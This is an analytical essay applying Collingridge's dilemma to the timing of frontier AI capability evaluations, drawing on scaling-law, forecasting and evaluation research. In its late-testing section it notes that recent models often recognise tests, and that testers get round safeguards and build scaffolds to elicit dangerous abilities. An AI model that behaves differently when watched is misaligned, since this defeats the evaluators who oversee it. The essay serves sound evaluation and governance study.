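# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of AI evaluations

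## Collingridge's dilemma and the moments when an AI model can be tested

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has spread, and changing it is expensive and slow. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the dilemma in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Writers on the governance of new technology have cited it ever since, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that few of them engage with the rest of his argument.

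AI developers face a version of Collingridge's dilemma when they test their models. An evaluation, or test, is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do (write working attack code, for instance, or coach a novice through a laboratory procedure) or how it tends to behave. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. If a developer tests early, before or during training, it can still change almost anything, but the model is unfinished. Testing the finished model shortly before or after release yields more information, but changing course by then is expensive.

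### Two problems in one sentence

Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". *A forensics of wishing* (Nordmann, 2010) quotes the passage at length. Genus and Stirling quote a more exact formulation from a few pages later in Collingridge's book: early in a technology's development, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant controlling" it, and later "control has become costly and slow".

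The early half of the dilemma is the information problem. Collingridge claims that people know too little about a young technology to "warrant" restricting it. How much more they would need to know depends on how much proof the decision-maker requires. A regulator prepared to act on strong suspicion has a smaller information problem than one who wants documented harm.

The second half of the dilemma, the control problem, comes late in a technology's life. Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for the way dependence, investment and interests build up around a technology. As these grow, so does the control cost, his term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Neither problem makes a dilemma alone, because people could act early if they could foresee the harm, and they could wait and see if the control cost stayed low.

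Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness mattered little for the examples he used. According to Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, and looked further back at the history of the car. Genus and Stirling also find system-built high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle across his 1980 and 1992 books. These are large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times, so a year or two hardly changes whether a decision counts as early.

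Developing a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, from scratch also takes hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, according to Bengio and colleagues. But the main training run lasts weeks or months, so "early" and "late" need to be defined before the argument can be applied to AI models.

Nordmann's more basic objection is that anyone who looks for the right moment to intervene wants to know remote outcomes now, and well enough to adjust them. He regards this as a wish to control the future, which no method can satisfy because people can act only in the present. He grants that Collingridge himself did not hope to escape the dilemma through foresight. The objection has force against forecasts of what a whole society will do with AI, but less against tests of a model, because the tester measures an object that already exists and is often predicting how that same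 object will behave a few months later.

### How well people have controlled risky technologies

In its strongest form, the dilemma makes good control impossible because people know too little at first and have too little power later. Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, thinks historical experience clearly refutes this strong form, although he also thinks the tension between knowledge and control is real and occurs almost everywhere. His article in the UCLA Law Review predates today's AI models, and its cases are mostly environmental. For each risk, he looks separately at knowledge conditions (whether people understand what causes the harm) and control conditions (whether they have the technical, legal and political means to act), because the two vary a good deal from case to case.

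In his judgement, society has handled three sorts of risk fairly well. One is the risk from new technology that does harm in a familiar way. A new factory process, for example, still burns fuel and discharges chemicals, and regulators know where these pollutants go and what they do. Regulators usually act late even here, as they did with polluting cars, but they catch up, provided that the environment can withstand the damage in the meantime.

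Another is the complex system with precaution built into it, such as civil aviation or nuclear power. Engineers cannot reliably calculate the chance of a rare catastrophe in such systems, but a small number of competent organisations run them, safety layers back each other up, and hardly anyone in politics opposes strict control. Nuclear power is an odd success to list, since Collingridge saw it as the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson defends the choice by comparing death tolls. The one large commercial reactor failure in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is projected to cause no deaths. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and is projected to kill some 4,000 more, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He adds that a few decades may be too short a record for judging very rare disasters, and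 that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unresolved problems.

The remaining successes are scientific research with some conceivable chance of catastrophe: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, later experiments to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals, and particle colliders. Knowledge of the danger was about as poor as it can be, and experts disagreed on whether it deserved attention at all. Control was unusually strong because public agencies paid for the work and the scientists formed a small community. In both biological cases, research paused while experts assessed the risk. The virus work was still on hold when Parson wrote. The DNA and collider research went ahead and nothing terrible happened, which he says may reflect good management or just luck.

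The hard cases also fall into three groups. The first is newly discovered ways of doing harm, which have caused most of the bitter environmental disputes, including those over smog from car exhaust, damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, and hormone disruption by industrial chemicals. The products were already in wide use when scientists found the mechanism, so honest doubt was difficult to tell apart from commercial resistance. Parson expects an unfamiliar mechanism to predict trouble better than an unfamiliar technology does. The second group is risks that depend on how people respond to a versatile capability, as with smartphones or the genetic enhancement of children. Controls on the technology restrict good and bad uses alike, and controls on the users are hard to enforce. The third is what he calls weakly defined technologies, where one name covers a loose and shifting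 collection of methods and aims. Rules written for the name apply to the wrong things, or people can avoid them by making small changes in method. He puts artificial intelligence in this group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

That placement suits "AI" as a whole better than a single general-purpose model. A particular model is a definite object, a very large file of numbers on a company's machines. It is hard to assess because it can do so many things and the harm depends on who uses it for what. In terms of knowledge, it is therefore closest to the smartphone, though it may also involve unfamiliar mechanisms. In terms of control, it looks more like a reactor or a collider before release, because few organisations can build one, they need specialised sites, and their staff understand the technology.

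But AI lacks two things that helped with reactors and colliders. There is no settled political agreement that strict control is necessary, and most of the money is private, so a public funding agency cannot halt the work. The favourable position can also end abruptly if a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then copy them and nobody can recall them. The severity of the dilemma therefore depends on where a model is in its life cycle.

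### The life of a model

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into stages, which they warn overlap in practice. Developers first decide how large the model will be and how much computing power to use, and they gather and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. These choices have lasting effects. For example, researchers have shown that filtering material on biological threats out of the data can keep a model from acquiring that knowledge at all. Developers then usually train miniature models to compare methods and estimate what a full-sized model would gain.

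Pretraining is the first phase of training and gives the model its general abilities. The model processes an immense number of examples, typically predicting the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

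Post-training shapes and extends those abilities. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise others. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Then they add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and "scaffolding" that lets the model plan, browse the web and run programs.

A company may use the resulting system internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The two main forms of release are selling access to the model on servers the company controls, which lets it restrict or close access later, and publishing the weights for download. After release, developers retrain the model in part, add tools and change filters without repeating pretraining, so the system people use in the autumn may differ considerably from the one testers examined in the spring.

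At each stage testers have something different to work with, and the developer has different things left to change.

| Stage | What there is to test | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and data | No model yet; only results from earlier models and analysis of possible misuse | Nearly everything, including whether to train the model at all |
| Small trial runs | Miniature models trained by a similar method | The method and the data, at little cost |
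| Pretraining | Checkpoints with growing but unpolished abilities | The rest of the run: pause it, stop it or alter the remaining data; the computing power already used is gone |
| Post-training | A usable model that changes from week to week | Behaviour, added skills and refusals; knowledge from pretraining is much harder to take out |
| Internal use | A finished or nearly finished model doing real work | Who may use it and for what, the safeguards around it, the date and form of release |
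| Release | The complete system, open to outside testers and ordinary users | Filters and access on the company's own servers; almost nothing in copies that others have downloaded |
| Updates | Records of real use and incidents, and each new version | The next version, and the safeguards on the current one |

There is no sharp boundary between early and late testing. A model one week from the end of post-training is nearly finished, so testing it then may give most of the information a late test would, before the release date is fixed.

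Developers have tended to test models late, when there is more to learn about them but less that can be changed. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to evaluation, argues that developers often test in an ad hoc way and too late to anticipate preventable harm. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits it to repeating evaluations, typically as a model "nears or completes training", but sets no interval in time or computing power. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that the field focuses mainly on tests before deployment and gives too little attention to testing during development and after release.

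Early tests can also address different questions from late ones. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025), which discusses the ethics of new technologies with quantum computing as a main example, argues that scrutiny should match a technology's maturity. Detailed assessment of consequences suits a mature technology, while at the start, the promises and expectations that people attach to it give researchers something firmer to study. The parallel with AI models is loose but useful. Before training, a developer can work out which harms a model of the planned kind might enable and what evidence would reveal them. The developer can measure whether the model actually has those harmful capabilities only once there is a model to test.

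### The evidence dilemma and the pacing problem

Most writers who apply Collingridge's dilemma to AI focus on governments. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses it to discuss when regulators should step in, and adds that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 call the regulator's difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too soon may adopt an ineffective or harmful rule that may then be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues attribute the difficulty to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their models that outsiders do not.

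The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but the risks differ. In Collingridge's dilemma, someone who decides late knows what is wrong but struggles to change it. In the evidence dilemma, harm happens during the wait, and the entrenchment to worry about is that of a bad regulation. The evidence dilemma is also about when to act on the available evidence, whereas a tester has to choose when to gather it. Better-timed tests would give governments more evidence, but a minister with excellent test results would still have to decide whether they were enough to act on.

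The "pacing problem" is a separate concept. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses the term for the built-in slowness of legal institutions compared with technological change, and credits the idea to work by legal scholars from 2007 and 2011. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. For example, some rules decide which models carry extra duties by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers, and a threshold based on training may miss these improvements.

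Passing laws faster helps with the pacing problem but not with the information problem. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would still not know what to put in it. A slow legislature can also lag behind a technology whose dangers were obvious from the first day, so the pacing problem can occur without the information problem.

### When to test and when to act

AI developers can act on a model's risks before or after they learn what it can do, whereas Collingridge's sentence treats learning and acting as simultaneous. A developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data acts before the model can be tested. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 without having established that the models could help novices develop biological weapons, because tests before release could not rule it out. Some developers make "if-then" commitments, in which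 they decide before testing which protections will apply if a model shows a given ability.

Other orders are possible too. A company can respond to an early warning from a checkpoint by making minor preparations, such as building a filter or booking outside experts, while it continues training and leaves the major decision until it has a better test. It can also restrict access first, test the finished model, and loosen the restriction if the results are good. Parson recommends a similar approach to poorly understood risks in general, which is to adopt controls before the evidence is in and make them easy to tighten or relax as it arrives.

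The separation weakens the information problem somewhat. Evidence too weak to justify abandoning a training run may still justify a week of extra testing, so whether an early test reveals enough depends on what the result will be used to decide. In AI evaluation, redirecting covers any change of course after a result, whether altering the training, adding safeguards, or delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model, and these changes differ greatly in the time and money they require.

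The case for a dilemma in AI evaluation also needs a premise that Collingridge's formulation leaves unstated. It must assume that there is no middle period when tests are already good enough and development is still easy enough to redirect. Such a period could exist even if early tests are poor, late tests are good, and redirecting gets steadily harder, provided the evidence improves faster than the difficulty rises.

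1. A test prevents harm only if somebody could act differently because of the result.
2. Early tests reveal too little about the finished model to justify the more costly kinds of redirecting.
3. Late tests reveal considerably more about the dangers that matter.
4. Redirecting costs more and takes longer after a late test than after an early one.
5. Some serious harm can occur before the late test, or before anyone can act on its result, for example while a company uses the model internally. (The dilemma can stand without this premise, but the premise makes waiting more dangerous.)
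6. No test in between, and no series of tests, gives good enough evidence while redirecting is still affordable.
7. Therefore every choice of when to test gives up either information that the developer needs or the room to use it.

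## What early tests reveal about later capability

The dilemma depends largely on the premise that early tests reveal too little about a finished model to justify expensive action. Developers can predict how a model will turn out by training much smaller models and extrapolating, testing checkpoints of the real model during training, or projecting the trend across earlier models. Each method predicts some things quite well, but the hardest things to predict include those a safety team most wants to know, such as whether the finished model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

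### Extrapolating from smaller models

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's size and the amount of text it trains on to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which amounts to this:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents a and b by training many small models. If a were 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger would halve the term A/Nᵃ, and the next tenfold increase would halve it again. The computing power needed for a run is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer who knows the constants can predict the loss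 achievable with a given amount of computing power before starting the run.

Estimating the constants takes more work than most researchers put in. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The predictions were accurate when the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but no law was visible with only 4. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because long-range predictions depend mostly on E, and small models give a poor estimate of it. A developer can shorten the extrapolation by using bigger trial models, but these cost more, so the developer saves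 less.

Loss matters to a safety team mainly as a guide to a model's abilities. According to evidence that Lourie and colleagues cite, models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or design. Changing the data breaks this link. A developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data may make the model safer, but also makes older models a poorer guide to what it can do. Even with identical data, developers can't use earlier models to look up the abilities that go with a loss none of those models has reached.

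With GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, OpenAI made it an engineering goal to predict a model's results from smaller training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as forecasting both training statistics and results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so that a company can plan and budget development in advance. Yet *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the prediction of a new model's capabilities "a fun guessing game". The goal and the remark are compatible because loss is much easier to predict than success on a particular task.

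Loss is an average over a very large number of small predictions, so a slightly better model has a slightly lower loss. But tasks are often all or nothing. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and a mistake on one step does not affect the chance of a mistake on the next. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 20th power.

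| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |

On a 20-step task, raising a model's success rate on each step from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 11 percentage points to its success rate on the whole task, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. A tester who watched the 0.80 model make 30 attempts would probably see 30 failures and could easily conclude that the task was out of reach. Small forecasting errors grow in the same way. If a forecaster predicts 0.95 per step and could be wrong by 0.01 either way, success on the whole task could be anywhere from 29% to 44%. Real tasks are less tidy, since some steps are harder than others and a model can sometimes notice and repair its mistakes.

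Researchers argued for several years about how common such jumps are. Some reported in 2022 that larger models had certain abilities that smaller ones lacked. Others showed in 2023 that a different way of scoring can make the jump disappear, as it would in the example if the tester scored each step. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that some jumps remain even so. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that models improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly. The set-up also mattered. Scores on a test called CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39% comes from one collection of models and counts only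 a simple kind of curve as predictable, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. It does mean that a developer has to establish separately whether each ability is predictable.

### Testing checkpoints during training

Testing checkpoints of a model during training avoids having to extrapolate from one model to another. But early in training, a model may fail every hard question, which leaves a forecaster with no trend to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) address this by running an expert's written solution through the model and recording statistics at each word, such as the probability the model gave to the word the expert used. These statistics can improve well before the test score does, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the right next step when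 shown the earlier steps.

They tried the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted the model's accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computing power. But on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the method was off by 4.9 points, while the prediction from loss was off by 0.1.

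Those 80,000 steps were about 6% of the pretraining run, so an early test could have revealed a good deal while it was still easy to change course. This is a counterexample to the dilemma, but a small one, because it involves a single modest model and multiple-choice questions that do not require long reasoning. Patel and colleagues have not shown that they can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems or on tasks that take a model many steps with tools, and many of the most worrying abilities are of these kinds.

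Choosing between two plans takes less information than predicting how well either will turn out. The same researchers used tiny models to rank 25 sets of training data for a model with a billion weights. With about 1/100,000 of the larger model's computing power, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs of datasets correctly. A developer might use a similar method to compare filtered and unfiltered data before pretraining, although this experiment ranked the data by ordinary test scores and did not measure hazardous knowledge.

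Prediction gets harder in post-training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and tested how well 11 language models and a range of statistical methods could forecast each run from its first 20%, settings and code. A perfect forecast scored 1, and one no better than assuming that the last observed value would never change scored 0. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

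These forecasts were of training curves, which are only indirectly related to dangerous abilities. Forecasts of the abilities themselves would probably be less accurate. However, giving the language model examples of related past runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. A company with good records of its own training should therefore be able to predict its next model better than an outsider can.

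### Projecting trends across past models

Forecasters can also estimate a new model's capabilities from those of its predecessors. One widely used trend is in the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, which evaluates frontier models, measures this with about 230 tasks from some 80 families, as described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A task's length is the time a human would need to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending this trend assumes that progress continues as before, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

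In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used this trend to forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. About a month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about 5, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

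Other forecasters predict benchmark scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which use the results of existing public models instead of specially trained small ones. They found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. However, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that the forecaster needs to test a new family of models on several benchmarks before predicting anything about it.

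Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and checking it on newer ones. The best method used release date to predict the general factor, then used the general factor to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Predicting the score directly from computing power gave an error of about 12 points. For their forecasts for January 2026, they replaced the general factor with public chatbot ratings because those exist for nearly all frontier models. That method had a typical error of 9.5 points in the comparison.

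Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 can now be checked against the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 alongside the median predictions of 421 survey respondents, most of them early in their AI careers.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
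| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73, with simple tools | 1.13 |

Most of these forecasts are good, considering how fast the scores were rising. The RE-Bench comparison is loose, because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks and Pimpale and colleagues were forecasting for agents that nobody had optimised. The Cybench forecasts are the exception, and they should worry a safety team, because Cybench is the benchmark in the table closest to a dangerous ability. Both were too low, by 16 and 20 points. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that developers had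 so far made little effort to score well on Cybench, which left more room for sudden improvement.

The survey's median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did so within the year. Epoch AI thinks the main mistake was underestimating how much a model could help people without expertise.

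Forecasts over longer periods have been less accurate. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast AI progress on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with what happened. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. Across all 38 questions with known answers, many of them about climate technology or weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Most of the large errors about AI capability have been underestimates, which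 are more dangerous than overestimates for anyone who relies on a forecast to postpone a test.

Outsiders are also short of data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems and found both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only 7. Most of the closed systems, including all of those from 2026, had no compute estimate, and none of the systems with published weights had a time horizon. Developers know their own computing budgets, so this problem mainly affects governments and independent researchers.

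Trends have a more basic weakness for timing tests because they predict the best score anyone will have achieved by a given date, while a developer has to decide what to do about one particular model. The developer cannot tell from the trend whether that model will break it.

### What a model gains after the checkpoint

Even a perfect measurement of a checkpoint would understate the capabilities of the system that people eventually use. Post-training, tools, extra computation at run time and better elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) all come later and can add very large gains.

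Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a file editor and two ways to run commands, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an even bigger change on a security test. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When other researchers built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times, which is a simple way to use more computation at run time.

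The change of scaffold on SWE-bench Verified also made a difference of 29 points, about twelve times the average error in the checkpoint forecasts for OLMo-3-7B. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that predicting what people will do with a model may be harder than predicting the model itself. Scaffolds keep improving after a model's release, so late tests are subject to some of the same uncertainty.

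The gain from post-training depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with the best results from post-trained models of similar computing power. The base models were already close to the best results on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions.

This led the same researchers to forecast the ceiling instead of the base model's own score. Using thousands of models with published weights, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They then checked the estimate against models released in the following months. It held up well on four of the six benchmarks, where between 96% and 100% of the newer models stayed under the estimated ceiling. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising as post-training improved.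 So a developer can sometimes predict what post-training will add, at least while methods stay much the same. However, the checks covered only the range of compute already in the data, and a frontier model is often at the edge of that range or outside it.

Testers can also narrow the gap by giving a checkpoint a short round of post-training and good tools before testing it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of current practice, warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. This preparation takes time and staff, and it cannot include techniques that nobody has invented yet.

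### Precursor abilities as a warning

In their safety plans, developers often avoid relying on an exact forecast by testing for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Evaluators first work out how a future model could cause harm and which abilities it would need to do so. They then design tasks that require those abilities and try hard to get the current model to complete them. If the model succeeds, the company pauses development or deployment until it has adequate protections. If the model fails, the company assumes it can safely train a somewhat more capable one before testing again.

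The 20-step task shows why this might work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will usually fail the whole task, but testing the steps separately shows that it is close. The ability to do single steps is a precursor that testers can detect well before the model can do the whole task reliably.

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that developers can depend on such warnings. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two tests. Both abilities may also arrive together, perhaps because some third change in the model produces them. The precursor may not be necessary at all, if the model can do the dangerous task by a route that the evaluators did not think of. A new scaffold could also improve both abilities at once, with no further training. They add that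 a model with most of the component skills might pick up the missing one from material in its prompt.

They concede that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they object that nobody can rigorously justify assuming such an order in general, or say how large the gap will be. They want developers to state and justify such assumptions before calling a model safe, and to halt development if they can't justify them.

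That demanding standard is better suited to judging claims that a model is safe than to deciding when to test. Missing an occasional warning is a strong reason not to rely on precursors alone, but they are still worth looking for because even a doubtful warning can justify a response that takes little effort.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model succeeds at a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they may just not have found the right method. Misuse is a partial exception, because evaluators only have to be better than potential attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they may have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training.

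A developer learns more from an early test that finds a dangerous capability than from one that doesn't. If a half-trained model can already do something dangerous, further training is unlikely to reverse that, and the finding may be enough to justify a costly change of course. If the model can't do it, it may still learn to with more training, or the evaluators may have missed something. The premise that early tests reveal too little therefore holds mainly for reassuring results. Most early results will be reassuring, though, because unfinished models can do less.

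### When the route to harm is known

Early tests are more useful when people already understand how the harm would happen, much as Parson found that society copes better with familiar mechanisms. Developers and outside specialists can then identify the steps that currently stop most people from succeeding. If novices who try to make a biological weapon mostly fail because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators can concentrate on whether the model makes up for that lack, and they can do this long before any model can help with the whole project.

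A developer that knows the bottleneck can also monitor it throughout training, by tracking the model's loss on scientific text from the relevant field or by giving partial credit for completing some of the steps in a hard task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies monitor such "leading indicators" and test more thoroughly if a model departs sharply from the pattern of its predecessors. If those tests confirm the concern, the companies may tighten security for the rest of the training run. The Forum also says that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world ability.

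Early tests are even more informative when a capability is limited mainly by knowledge. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, base models were already near their final level on a knowledge test, so a checkpoint from late in pretraining should give a fair picture of what the finished model will know about pathogens, for example. The same checkpoint would be a much poorer guide to whether the finished system could carry out a long cyberattack, which depends more on post-training and tools. This inference rests on a general benchmark rather than tests of hazardous knowledge, but it suggests that developers could reasonably test knowledge early and wait longer before drawing conclusions about long, multi-step tasks.

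Specialists can also choose the wrong bottleneck. A model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats might still help in an untested way, and an attacker could combine two models with complementary strengths. There is no agreed list of the steps a model would need to take to cause harm on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might find a route that humans had missed, in which case evaluators would be measuring the wrong ability, even if they could forecast it accurately.

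## What late tests reveal, and what they miss

Late tests reveal considerably more than early ones about most dangerous abilities, because testers can measure the finished model instead of guessing what post-training will add or which tools it will have. They are a better guide to these abilities than to how a model will behave when nobody is testing it, because recent models often recognise tests. Outside testers also rarely have time to run all the tests that a finished model makes possible.

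### Testing the complete system

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models from several companies, some of them before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers roughly its first year, describes how its testers draw out a model's abilities by rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on questions from the relevant field, getting round its safeguards and building scaffolds. With a finished model, they only have to supply what a capable user might add. Even so, AISI thought it was still far from being able to claim that its tests reached the most a determined user could achieve. The testers would also overestimate a model's abilities if they refined their methods on the same tasks they use for scoring, so they keep two separate sets of tasks.

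Safeguards are easier to test late, because developers usually add filters towards the end. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. A test of the bare model would produce the same result for both products, even though Fable's filters, if they work, block much of the dangerous help that the model could otherwise give the public. Testers have to attack the filters to find out whether they work.

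For misuse, some of the most direct evidence comes from "uplift" trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Anthropic ran a related exercise with teams of experts for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests. Participants worked on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that other people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new and which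 technical details mattered.

The time savings are rough because graders and participants had to estimate how the work would have gone without the model. Still, the exercise produced evidence that a checkpoint could not have produced, such as the significant trouble teams had with the product and its tools, problems that Anthropic did not necessarily blame on the model. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, considers the improvement over earlier models modest and doubts that this kind of trial would warn of a sudden jump.

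A finished model can also be too capable for existing tests to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend, based partly on what it knew about earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. A late tester who runs out of hard tasks therefore has to extrapolate, much as an early tester does.

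Harder tasks can be very expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, gave an example in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client wanted a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

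### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's pre-release test results and its behaviour in use. They report that reliable testing before release has become harder, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

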